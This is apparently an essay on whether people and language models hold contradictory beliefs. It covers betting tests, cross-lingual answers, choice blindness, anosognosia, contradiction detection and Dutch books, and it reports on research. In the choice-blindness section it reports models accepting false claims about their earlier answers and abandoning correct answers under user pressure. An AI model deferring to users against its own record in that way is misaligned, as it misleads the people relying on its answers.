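Suppose a model outputs a 40 per cent probability that a patient has kidney disease, but rejects a bet that wins two points if she has it and loses one if she doesn't. The bet gains 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, so the two outputs seem to contradict each other. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1).

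Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision. Many of the decisions were equivalent and differed only in whether the prompt described them as a bet, a probability threshold or a balance between two kinds of error.

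They then tested whether a single number for the model's degree of belief in each case could predict its answers. For the most capable models, it usually could, putting pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The models' stated probabilities also predicted their decisions well. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their probability threshold was often higher for placing a bet than for making an equivalent decision. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, so treating them as a general feature of language models is out of date.

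Even in the weaker models, reluctance to bet isn't good evidence of two beliefs. A model might use the same belief each time but require a higher probability before it bets. If so, it should never be less willing to bet on a patient it thinks is more likely to be ill. If it had separate beliefs for probabilities and bets, it could rank the patients differently in each. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, but this didn't detectably improve their predictions.

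That is good evidence for a single belief in these tasks, but all 16 questions came with the same description of the case, so the test could have missed a contradictory belief that appears only in a different context. Lewis would have passed a similar test if he had been asked every question on Nassau Street and none on the train.

Reasoning can also lead the same model to different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which line of reasoning came before. The difference arose while the models were reasoning and need not have been stored beforehand, whether we count each model as several believers or as one that keeps changing its mind.

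### Two beliefs or one unreliable one

Suppose a model gives a museum's opening date as 1890 when asked in English and 1910 when asked in German. It may have learned a different date in each language, or its uncertainty about the date may have produced two different answers by chance. Three tests would help distinguish these explanations.

| | One uncertain belief | A belief for each language |
|---|---|---|
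| Ask for the date 100 times in each language | A similar mix of dates in both | Mostly 1890 in English and 1910 in German |
| Ask whether the museum was open in 1900 | A similar mix of yes and no in both | Mostly yes in English and no in German |
| Train the model on English texts that give the date as 1925 | The answer changes in both languages | The answer changes only in English |

Each repetition of a question should start a new conversation, because earlier answers can influence later ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities for the possible answers drifted over roughly the first five repetitions and then settled. That drift is a change in how the model responds to its own output, and it would occur even if the model had stored nothing contradictory.

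A consistent difference between languages could also come from a misunderstanding. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely recall facts consistently across languages when they fail to match the names involved. If the model takes the museum's German name for a different museum, its answers don't contradict each other. The same is true of someone who thinks "all ducks" means all kinds of duck. The researchers should therefore first check that the model treats both names as referring to the same place.

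An answer that changes under pressure is weaker evidence of a second belief. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, point out that two beliefs can be equally probable and yet unequally secure. A model may be as confident that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of the other claims the model doesn't reject that leave P above a threshold for belief when the model takes them as given:

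stability of P = (number of such claims *x* for which Pr(P given *x*) is above the threshold) / (number of such claims).

They estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models. Among equally probable beliefs, the less stable ones shifted more on average under repeated challenge in 83 per cent of model-topic combinations. So if the model gives up 1890 when a user objects, it may only have failed to rule out other dates, without having a second compartment in which the date is 1910.

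Researchers can also track competing answers inside a model. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes further training on pairs of biographies that agree about a person except for one detail. When the model completes a sentence such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", researchers can measure how strongly it favours each answer it has learned. If it favours both strongly in the same sentence, the model has stored a conflict but hasn't divided it between contexts. In the museum example, it would be evidence of compartments if the model favoured 1890 strongly and 1910 weakly when answering in English, and did the reverse in German.

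The correction test is the most informative of the three because it doesn't depend on how the model phrases its answers. If the German date stays at 1910 after the model has learned 1925 in English, the two answers must depend at least partly on different stored information. If both dates change, the model could still have two separate entries, and the new training may have happened to change both.

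## Is bringing two beliefs together enough for the conflict to be noticed?

Suppose a model has learned two different opening dates for a museum and writes both in one answer. On the simplest version of the access view, the model would now notice the conflict, because only the separation of the dates had hidden it. On the motivated-division view, some agents would resist. A person with a reason to keep two beliefs apart would change the subject or explain one of them away when both came up. But retrieval is only the first of the three steps of detection, and an agent with no such motive can still fail to compare its beliefs or to recognise that they conflict.

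### Feeling torn

Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna (2002), in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, studied students with mixed views of abortion and capital punishment. They asked how favourable a student's view was if she considered only the good points, and how unfavourable it was if she considered only the bad ones. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3, and the conflict between them was

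conflict = (weaker rating)² / (stronger rating).

Someone who answers 3 and 3 scores 3, while someone who answers 3 and 1 scores only a third.

They measured simultaneous access by applying the same formula to the speed of the answers. If Nora answers both questions in one second, both speeds are 1 and her score is 1. If she takes four seconds to answer the question about the bad points, that speed is a quarter and her score falls to a sixteenth. So a high score means that both sides come to mind quickly and at about the same speed.

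In a telephone survey of 198 students, conflict about abortion was much more strongly associated with feeling torn among students with high simultaneous access. For these students, each standard deviation of conflict was associated with a 0.55 standard deviation increase in how torn they felt, compared with 0.19 for students with low access. For capital punishment, the figures were 0.32 and 0.04. A laboratory study of 69 students found the same pattern.

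To test whether having both sides readily in mind causes the discomfort, Newby-Clark and colleagues recruited 154 women with some mixed feelings about abortion. Half rated its good and bad points, then copied their ratings onto two more forms, supposedly for other researchers. The others skipped this task. Copying made both sides come to mind more readily. Among women who valued consistency, the conflict in their views then strongly predicted how torn they felt (0.77), but it barely did so among similar women who had copied nothing (0.05). Copying made no difference to women who cared less about consistency.

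These results support the access view's claim that a conflict can lie dormant until both sides come to mind. They provide less evidence about noticing contradictions. Nora can consistently believe that capital punishment satisfies a desire for justice and that it sometimes kills innocent people. The women who cared little about consistency may also have seen the conflict without minding it, so discomfort is an unreliable sign that someone has noticed.

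Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that people may deliberately keep conflicting thoughts from coming to mind together, for example by distracting themselves, because the conflict is unpleasant. This would be a simple form of motivated division, and people who value consistency would have the most reason to do it. The third study offers little support for this idea, since both sides came to mind no less readily for the women who valued consistency. However, the timing test came after the questions about feeling torn, and those questions may have undone any effort to keep the two sides apart.

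### A ball falling in a train

Bascandziev (2020), in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, asked 575 American adults to imagine a train moving at a constant 100 miles per hour while a claw on its ceiling drops a ball. Many said the ball would land behind the point directly below the claw, as if a moving object had a push inside it that starts to run out once the object is released. The ball actually lands directly below the claw.

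The participants then imagined standing at the equator, where the Earth's spin carries them east at about 1,000 miles per hour. Most correctly said they would not feel anything pushing them backwards. Participants were also more confident about questions like this than about the ball. Finally, they answered the first set of questions again. Some had first been warned to think about how their new answers related to their earlier ones. Others had read a statement of what followed from the new questions, including that the floor of a vehicle won't move out from under someone who jumps.

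| Help given | Correct answers at first (out of 4) | Correct answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.43 |
| A warning to relate the answers | 2.35 | 2.75 |
| A statement of what follows | 2.23 | 2.61 |

People who received no help did not improve significantly. They had expressed both beliefs within a few minutes, and hardly anyone cares where an imaginary ball lands, so they had no motive for missing the conflict. The warning contained no physics, yet it helped about as much as the statement did. Apparently most people who were able to see the conflict had just not looked for it.

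If people had taken the warning only as a hint that their first answers were wrong and switched indiscriminately, their scores would have fallen, because more than half of their first answers were right.

An access theorist could say that the two beliefs were still not available at the same moment, but would need evidence of this besides the failure itself. Response times like Nora's could provide it, if the experimenter measured them for both beliefs just before asking about the ball again.

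Some participants may also have had no contradiction to notice. Someone may think she feels no push at the equator because her feet are on the ground, and that the ball falls behind because the claw has let go of it. These beliefs conflict only if she also thinks that whatever keeps her moving with the Earth would keep the ball moving with the train. The statement made this link explicit, and about a quarter of the people who read it disagreed with it.

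About 74 per cent of that group accepted the statement, but only 65 per cent of their final answers were right, so some people seem to have accepted it and then given answers that contradicted it. Bascandziev thinks they either saw no contradiction or didn't know how to resolve it.

### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to confront people with opinions they had just rejected. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements beside the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should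 be permitted.

The experimenters had participants read some statements aloud and explain their ratings, after reversing two of the statements. Participants noticed only 47 per cent of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Some 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

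The participants knew that "forbidden" and "permitted" conflict, so they missed the contradiction either because they could no longer recall their original answers or because they didn't check the page against them. They resemble the official who trusted her own forged diary, except that they had only a few minutes to forget.

A simpler explanation is that many of them had no settled opinion. Hall and colleagues resist this because it would imply that half the Swedish population has no articulated attitudes about prominent moral issues. They call this conclusion uninviting, but it isn't obviously false. A better argument against the simpler explanation is that people missed 31 per cent of reversals even when they had chosen an extreme rating. Still, a person can give an extreme rating to a question she has barely thought about.

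Motive doesn't seem to explain much here either. People had no evident reason to prefer the reversed opinion, although some may have defended it to avoid looking confused. Those who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at spotting the trick.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 15 language models. After a model had made a choice, the researchers calmly told it that it had chosen the other option, while its real answer was still in the conversation. Six models detected almost every false claim. Four others were significantly more likely to accept the false claim when the researchers removed the reasoning from the original answer and left only the choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

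DeepSeek-R1 could still read its real choice, so lack of access is a poor explanation. It may not have compared the claim with the record, or it may have noticed the mismatch and deferred to the user. Another condition shows that deference matters. When the researchers described the earlier choice correctly but pressed models to change it, models that had reliably rejected false attributions gave in, although they hadn't forgotten what they had chosen.

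An agent can also notice that something is wrong but misunderstand why. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly replaced the word "the" in models' answers while the models were writing. One Qwen model, answering a question about the English alphabet, found "doormat" in its answer and attributed it to a typing error by the user. A larger Qwen model apologised for writing "rowboat", as if the mistake were its own. An agent that misunderstands its beliefs in this way could detect a real conflict between them and change the belief that didn't need correcting.

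### Denying a paralysed arm

Some people who become paralysed on one side after a stroke insist that they can still move normally. Neurologists call this *anosognosia*. A patient may say that she has just clapped her hands while her left hand lies motionless in her lap. She encounters evidence against her belief whenever she tries to move that hand.

Some patients seem to register their paralysis without admitting it. In 2010, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues asked 14 stroke patients to complete sentences without using the obvious ending. Compared with patients who knew they were paralysed, those who denied it were slowed more by sentences about disability than by other unpleasant sentences. Yet the patients in denial said the disability sentences had little to do with them.

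The delay, like the skin responses in the voice experiments, is evidence that the topic of disability affected the patients, but not that they held a second belief. They had probably spent days hearing doctors and relatives contradict them about their arms, which could make the topic distracting even for someone who sincerely thought the doctors were wrong.

Fotopoulou and colleagues described a more striking case in 2009. They filmed a woman with anosognosia as she answered questions about her paralysis, then showed her the recording. She immediately acknowledged that she was paralysed and did not deny it again.

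The woman recognized her mistake without needing to be told what the video showed, but she could do so only because a camera had recorded the evidence. If Lewis's diary counts as an outside check, so should her video.

She could have looked at her arm at any time, so it is puzzling that she needed a video. One explanation of anosognosia is that the brain's plan to move the arm feels to the patient like a real movement, and this feeling outweighs the signs that the arm stayed still. While watching the recording, she saw herself as someone else would, and she wasn't trying to move. If this explanation is right, trying to move her arm, the most natural test for her, would have failed every time because the attempt produced the illusion that she had moved it.

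Her quick recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that she had been protecting herself from an unbearable truth, because the video presented that truth more starkly than ever and she accepted it. Doctors also report anosognosia more often after damage to the right half of the brain, which paralyses the left side of the body, although paralysis on the right is no less upsetting. This comparison is imperfect because damage to the left half often impairs speech, so some patients may be unable to express a denial. A single recovery can't rule out motives in other patients, but it suggests that denial of something terrible need not be motivated.

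### Contradictions in a prompt

A language model can have all the conflicting statements in its prompt at once. Suppose a prompt says that town B is 2 kilometres east of town A, C is 3 kilometres east of B, and A is 1 kilometre east of C. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot, because they would place A 6 kilometres east of itself.

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models 380 contradictory sets of this general kind. They asked for the direction from one object to another and told the models to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information conflicted. GPT-4o did so for 15 per cent of the sets, DeepSeek-R1 for 58.42 per cent, o1-mini for 91.32 per cent and o4-mini for 98.95 per cent.

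GPT-4o was probably looking for contradictions when it failed to notice them, since the prompt had mentioned that there might be some. It also did badly when similar chains of directions were consistent, getting about 72 per cent of the relations wrong on each axis, which is worse than guessing between east and west. A model that can't work out where the towns are has little chance of noticing that the directions contradict each other. The best model, o4-mini, made almost no mistakes on the consistent chains.

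These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so GPT-4o's score is a poor guide to what current systems miss. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because Lin and colleagues do not report how often the models called consistent sets inconsistent. A model that called every set inconsistent would have scored 100 per cent.

Such false alarms do occur. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, gives this example:

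- Statement A: "B is true."
- Statement B: "C is false."
- Statement C: "A is false and B is true."

The three statements resemble "This sentence is false", but they have exactly one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false. Each statement then either describes the others correctly or is itself false, as required. No statement can be settled first, because the truth of A depends on B, which depends on C, which depends on A and B. To find the solution, one has to try out combinations.

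Bae gave four openly available models 56 circular puzzles, each with a single solution, and matching puzzles that replaced a few references with "true" or "false". This broke the circle without changing the solution. The models wrongly called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the matching ones. They answered 32 per cent of the circular puzzles correctly, compared with 72 per cent of the matching ones.

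The circular puzzles were harder, but difficulty alone can't explain why the models called them inconsistent so often. Bae also rewrote them as ordinary lists of constraints that never mentioned truth. The models answered only 18 per cent of these correctly, yet called them inconsistent much less often than the circular versions. The models seem to treat circular statements about truth as a sign of contradiction, which is correct for the liar paradox but not for Bae's example.

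When circular puzzles had no solution, the models correctly answered that there was none 64 per cent of the time. But they gave the same answer 43 per cent of the time when puzzles had one or more solutions. Anyone who ignored these false alarms would greatly overestimate the models' ability to recognise contradictions. The models were fairly small, and the effect varied from about 12 points in two of them to 57 in another, so larger systems might do much better.

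### Raining, but not believed to be

Some combinations of statements are odd without being inconsistent. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true of someone indoors with the curtains closed. But the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that she couldn't sensibly assert it, because she would be presenting herself as believing that it is raining and then denying that she does.

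Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences like this, spoken by a character called Robin. Like people, the models generally judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. Their answers also depended on whether Robin was really asserting anything. When she was reading the first half from a worksheet in class and then adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points if the models reasoned first and by 40 if they didn't.

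That looks like an understanding of what assertion commits a speaker to. But Zheng and colleagues then asked the models about a hypothetical Robin, who has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what Robin would say, most models rejected "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is" and had her say that it wasn't safe. Yet many of the same models described someone in exactly Robin's position when asked who would say the odd sentence.

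The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, so they may have recalled a famous puzzle and applied what philosophers say about it. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the mismatch between the two tasks also supports this explanation. A model can therefore recognise a conflict in a familiar form without having a general method for finding it elsewhere. It could call Robin's sentence absurd and still report a belief of its own that its other answers contradict.

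### Finding the step that failed

An experimenter can tell these failures apart by showing an agent the conflicting beliefs and changing one thing at a time. The table gives the result to expect if only one failure is present.

| Change | The agent hadn't compared its beliefs | It couldn't recognise the conflict | It had a motive to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it to compare them | It finds the conflict | It still misses the conflict | It avoids comparing them or explains the conflict away |
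| State the missing inference | It finds the conflict | It finds the conflict | It disputes the inference |
| Attribute the beliefs to someone else | It still misses the conflict | It still misses the conflict | It finds the conflict |

Bascandziev's unaided participants mostly belong in the first column, because a warning to relate their answers was enough to help. Those who still answered wrongly after the warning more likely belong in the second, along with GPT-4o, which was looking for a contradiction but couldn't follow the directions. Bae's models failed at recognition in a different way, by reporting contradictions that weren't there. The test therefore also needs consistent sets of beliefs. People could make the same mistake if hearing that their beliefs may conflict makes them too ready to agree.

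Choice blindness probably belongs in the first column too, though participants may instead have forgotten their original opinions or held them only weakly. Hall and colleagues could have checked this by asking some participants to recall their original answers before reading the altered page. Anyone who recalled her answer correctly and then defended its opposite would have failed to compare the two answers.

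None of these experiments gives clear evidence of a motive. Carlos, who talked himself into expecting to pass his driving test, would be a better subject. He could read about a stranger with the same record and hopes, and say whether the stranger's confidence fits the evidence. If he saw the problem in the stranger's case but not in an identical description of himself, motive would be the most likely explanation. The descriptions would have to include everything he considers relevant. Otherwise, he could reasonably say he knew more about his own chances.

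*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a language model irrationally stuck to its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but that this bias nearly disappeared when the model was told the answer came from another model of similar size. Another model's answer should, if anything, have counted for more, because it was less likely to repeat the first model's own mistakes. This result resembles the third column, but a model with nothing to protect could pick up the same habit from text written by people who stand by what they have said.

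In experiments on models, it also helps to separate noticing a conflict from giving in to pressure. The experimenter can ask a model which answer it gave before asking whether it wants to change that answer. If the model correctly says that it chose the first option, then agrees under pressure that it prefers the second, it has access to the conflict and has recognised it. Better memory or more reasoning about the options would not stop it from giving in.

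## How far can an agent check its own beliefs?

An agent that had overcome every obstacle described so far could recall all its beliefs in every context, would want to find its contradictions, and would never make a mistake in reasoning. It might still miss some contradictions, because there may be too many combinations of beliefs to search.

### The cost of checking everything

An agent can test its beliefs for consistency with a truth table. Each row assigns "true" or "false" to every basic proposition in those beliefs. If all the beliefs are true in at least one row, they are consistent. A table for *n* propositions has 2ⁿ rows, so each added proposition doubles the number of rows.

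Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks one row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the Big Bang, which he placed 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows by now. A truth table for 138 independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ rows, or more than 3 × 10⁴¹. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more propositions in the same time.

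Cherniak criticises the principle, which he associates with Quine and Davidson, that we must interpret people as perfectly consistent except for confusions they could correct. His calculation shows that nobody could meet this standard by brute force. It does not count against the weaker claim that we can identify someone's beliefs only if most of them are consistent.

Comparing beliefs in small groups takes less computation but is still slow. Cherniak roughly estimates that a person stores 2.3 million words, concepts, facts, memories and goals. At a thousand comparisons a second, comparing every pair would take about 84 years. Lewis's contradiction about Princeton involves three beliefs, and checking every group of three at that rate would take about 64 million years.

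There are better methods than truth tables, but probably none that is always fast. Testing propositional consistency is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution (here, a row that makes all the beliefs true). "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. If any NP-complete problem could be solved quickly, so could every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but it remains a conjecture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains.

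If the conjecture is true, no method is quick for every possible set of beliefs, but some method might still be quick for the beliefs that people or machines actually have. Programs called SAT solvers often settle engineering problems with many thousands of propositions, because they can rule out huge blocks of rows at once. The difficulty of the worst cases also doesn't explain why someone misses a particular contradiction, since some, like Lewis's, take only a little geometry to find.

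Much depends on how the beliefs are connected. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, cites a standard result that a consistency check takes roughly

*n* × *d*^(*w* + 1)

steps, where *n* is the number of questions the beliefs are about, *d* is the number of possible answers to each, and *w* is the *treewidth*, a measure of how tangled the connections are. If Cherniak's 138 propositions formed a chain, with each belief linking one proposition to the next, the treewidth would be 1. The check would then take about 138 × 2² = 552 steps.

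### Three contexts that cannot all be right

Suppose Tessa is planning a party and has heard about her guests from different people. At work, she believes that Ann and Ben will either both come or both stay away. At choir, she believes the same about Ben and Carl. At home, she believes that exactly one of Ann and Carl will come. This is one of Heng's examples, with A, B and C standing for whether Ann, Ben and Carl come.

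| Context | Belief | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A = B | Ann and Ben both come, or neither does |
| Choir | B = C | Ben and Carl both come, or neither does |
| Home | A ≠ C | Ann comes without Carl, or Carl without Ann |

Any two of these beliefs can be true together. If she is right at work and at choir, either all three guests come or none do. If she is right at choir and at home, either Ann comes alone or Ben and Carl come without her. But the three beliefs can't all be true, because A = B and B = C imply A = C.

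Tessa's conflict is harder to find than Lewis's. A friend who asked Lewis about the railway both on the street and on the train would have heard two different answers. Asking Tessa about any one guest would not reveal her conflict, because every context that covers that guest leaves open whether the guest will come.

Heng points out that such comparisons fail to reveal the conflict only because each context leaves several possibilities open. Suppose Tessa had settled on a guest list in each context, choosing Ann and Ben at work and Ben and Carl at choir. At home she would have to leave out either Ann or Carl, which would contradict one of the other lists. An agent can therefore expose some hidden conflicts by making itself give definite answers.

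### When comparing pairs is enough

Database designers face Tessa's problem when they store information in several tables that share some columns. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, describe a theorem that Catriel Beeri, Ronald Fagin, David Maier and Mihalis Yannakakis published in 1983. Two contexts agree if they allow exactly the same combinations of answers to the questions they share. According to the theorem, agreement between every pair of contexts is enough to guarantee that all of them are consistent together exactly when the contexts overlap without cycles.

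Contexts are "without cycles" if they can be arranged in a tree so that, for every question, the contexts that cover it form one connected part of the tree. Tessa's work and choir contexts form a tree with a single branch, because they share only the question about Ben. Adding her home context creates a cycle, because each pair of contexts then shares a question about a different guest.

The tree lets an agent build a complete picture one context at a time. Suppose Tessa starts with her beliefs at work and assumes that Ann and Ben will come. Her beliefs at work and at choir agree about Ben, so her choir beliefs must allow some list that includes him, and she adds Carl. In a tree, she can continue like this without ever returning to a question by another route. But if she goes on to her beliefs at home, she returns to Ann, who is already on the list, and finds that Ann can't be on it if Carl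 is.

A cycle allows this kind of contradiction but does not guarantee it. If Tessa believed at home that Ann and Carl would either both come or both stay away, her contexts would still overlap in the same way, but her beliefs would be consistent.

She could also restore the guarantee by thinking about all three guests in one new context. The old contexts would still overlap in a triangle, but each could now attach directly to the new one, so the whole arrangement would count as a tree. No set of guest lists in the new context could agree with all three old ones, so comparing the new context with each old one in turn would expose the conflict. The theorem therefore gives a mathematical reason why simultaneous access matters, at least for beliefs that overlap in cycles.

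### Consistent everywhere and impossible overall

In *Contextuality*, Abramsky (2020) calls this pattern local consistency with global inconsistency. His first example is the Penrose tribar, a drawing of three bars joined at right angles to form a triangle. Each corner looks like an ordinary joint between two bars, but no solid object could have all three corners as drawn.

The same pattern occurs in quantum physics. In each trial, Alice measures one of two properties of a particle while Bob, far away, measures one of two properties of another. Over many trials, their results are consistent wherever two kinds of measurement overlap, yet no assignment of values to all four properties could have produced them. Abramsky stresses that nobody ever observes a contradiction, because nobody can measure all four properties together.

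Physicists trust the measurements and conclude that the properties have no values independent of how one measures them. Tessa, who only ever thinks about two guests at a time, is in a similar position, but she should conclude that at least one of her beliefs is false, because Ann will either come to the party or not.

Reasoning from one context to the next would not necessarily help Tessa either. In *Logic of Local Inference for Contextuality in Quantum Physics and Beyond*, Kishida (2016) developed a logic for carrying conclusions between contexts, in which each step must fit inside a single context. To find her contradiction, Tessa would have to infer A = C from A = B and B = C, but that step involves three guests and none of her contexts covers more than two.

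Larger cycles can escape larger checks. Abramsky, Barbosa and colleagues (2015), in *Contextuality, Cohomology and Paradox*, discuss *liar cycles*, in which each statement in a list asserts that the next one is true, except for the last, which asserts that the first is false. Treated as equations, they look like this:

x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ = xₙ, xₙ ≠ x₁

Any *n* − 1 of these equations are consistent, but all *n* together are not. An agent that compared its beliefs ten at a time would miss the contradiction in a cycle of eleven.

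It would find the cycle easily by following the links. If x₁ is true, so is x₂, and so on up to xₙ, which makes x₁ false. If x₁ is false, the same steps make it true. For beliefs like these, which say only that two things match or differ, Heng gives a method that takes time proportional to the number of things and links. An agent that knows where its contexts overlap can therefore find contradictions that no check of a fixed size would catch.

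Such cycles also occur in practice. Researchers often link vocabularies from different databases by marking which terms mean the same thing. A chain of these links can start at one term, pass through other vocabularies and end at a different term in the first vocabulary. This is a collision, because it implies that two distinct things are identical. In 23 of 45 public networks of this kind, Heng, of the company Tote AI, found collisions that no pairwise check could detect. When language-model agents with separate views merged vocabularies, they created such collisions in 9 of 40 tasks, and a check of the whole network removed them in all nine. The count for the agents depends on the rule that two terms in one vocabulary never mean the same thing, but real vocabularies can contain harmless duplicates.

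Repairing contradictions can be harder than finding them. Even when each belief is only that two things are "same" or "opposite", finding the fewest changes that make a large set consistent is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Tessa's case is easy because she has only three beliefs and changing any one of them would make the set consistent, but she can't work out which one is wrong by logic alone.

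### Proving that there is no contradiction

Tessa's beliefs concern three yes-or-no questions, so an eight-row truth table would settle whether they are consistent. Arithmetic has infinitely many numbers, so no table can cover them all.

If a formal theory of arithmetic is inconsistent, a computer that can recognise its axioms will eventually find a contradiction by listing every proof in order of length. If the theory is consistent, the search will run forever, and even a billion proofs without a contradiction won't rule out one in the next proof.

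Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every set of premises and every conclusion in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the conclusion follows. A conclusion follows exactly when the premises are inconsistent with its denial, so no algorithm can test every set of beliefs for consistency either. Cherniak remarks that the perfectly logical agents in standard theories of rationality would have to do what Church proved no algorithm can do. He found no earlier discussion of this point.

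One might hope that a theory could at least prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any theory that meets these conditions:

- It is consistent.
- An algorithm can recognise its axioms.
- It contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, with numbers standing for formulas. Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers, is more than enough.
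- The claim of consistency takes a standard form, roughly that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from these axioms.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would be little comfort anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

Other ways of supporting consistency remain available despite the theorem. Set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, though anyone who doubts arithmetic may well doubt set theory too. Peano arithmetic can also prove the consistency of any particular finite set of its own axioms, but not of the whole infinite set. The theorem does not apply to the examples of Tessa's guests and Lewis's streets, where the agent can establish consistency by describing one possible situation in which all the beliefs are true.

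The theorem is about formal theories, so it doesn't show that people can never be sure of their own consistency. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind is not algorithmic, or there is some truth of arithmetic that it can never master, or both. Charlesworth (2016) notes a well-known weakness in this argument. It assumes that if human reasoning is equivalent to a formal system, the system is consistent, which is a strong assumption of infallibility. Lewis didn't infer everything from his inconsistent beliefs, so a theory that includes every consequence of its axioms is a poor model of how he reasoned.

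### Betting against a divided agent

Degrees of belief can also conflict, and philosophers use bets to reveal these conflicts. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if some claim is true, at a price that matches the agent's probability for the claim. If someone can combine such trades so that the agent loses money whatever happens, the agent's probabilities are incoherent. Such a combination is called a *Dutch book*.

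Suppose a language model gives a 70 per cent probability that a museum opened before 1900 when asked in English, but 40 per cent when asked in German. A trader buys a ticket from the model in German for 40p, which pays £1 if the museum opened before 1900, and sells it an identical ticket in English for 70p. The trader gains 30p whatever the opening date.

| | The museum opened before 1900 | It opened later |
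|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought in German | Gains 60p | Loses 40p |
| Ticket sold in English | Loses 30p | Gains 70p |
| Trader's total | Gains 30p | Gains 30p |

The model's probabilities may be coherent in each language, like every row of Elga and Rayo's access table. Its loss comes from combining the two, and it could not have predicted that loss with access to only one of the prices.

Some sure losses arise only when bets from three contexts are combined. Tessa has three beliefs, one in each context, and at most two of them can be true. If she is 90 per cent confident of each, she will pay 90p for a ticket that returns £1 if that belief is true. Tickets on all three cost her £2.70 and return at most £2, so she loses at least 70p. Tickets on any two would not guarantee a loss, because both could pay out.

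When *N* claims cannot all be true, a coherent agent's probabilities for them add up to no more than *N* − 1. Abramsky uses this inequality to derive a version of Bell's theorem, which concerns experiments like Alice and Bob's. In his example, if the particles carry fixed values, four claims about the results cannot all be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 3, but quantum mechanics predicts a total of 3.25.

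Dragonevskiy applies such bets to language models in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026). He argues that learning to predict text can make a model incoherent even if it learns perfectly. Suppose two authors each wrote half the texts about the museum. The first, who dates it before 1900, wrote 80 per cent of the formal texts and 20 per cent of the casual ones. The second, who dates it later, wrote the rest. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the earlier date a probability of 80 per cent after a formal question and 20 per cent after a casual one. A trader can then make a sure profit of 60p by betting in both styles.

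More data would not remove this conflict, because each probability is correct as a prediction of what the text will say. The conflict becomes a mistake only when someone asks when the museum actually opened, since the style of the question is no evidence of the date. This argument applies to a model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train their models further, which could reduce the conflict or increase it.

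Dragonevskiy then measured the effect in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. He asked about 600 sets of related claims in several formats and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee. On the measure he had chosen in advance, the models were almost coherent within each format. The median profit was at most 2.4 per cent of the stake, below the 5 per cent he had set as the minimum worth pursuing.

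After seeing these results, he compared answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian with answers to true-or-false questions in English. The average sure profit rose to between 2.1 and 15.1 per cent, depending on the model. He divides each stake between the two tickets, so the museum bet in the table would count as 15 per cent. The largest model did worse than a model less than half its size. In bets on rewordings and denials of claims, the largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median loss was over 40 per cent when it compared the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers.

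These results are suggestive, but the models are small and Dragonevskiy had not planned the comparison between formats. The language and the type of question changed together, so it isn't clear which caused the differences. A model can also be coherent without having good judgment. One that gives every claim and its denial a probability of 50 per cent can never incur this kind of loss, and neither can one that is certain of a consistent set of falsehoods. Dragonevskiy found that his largest model was nearly certain of almost everything.

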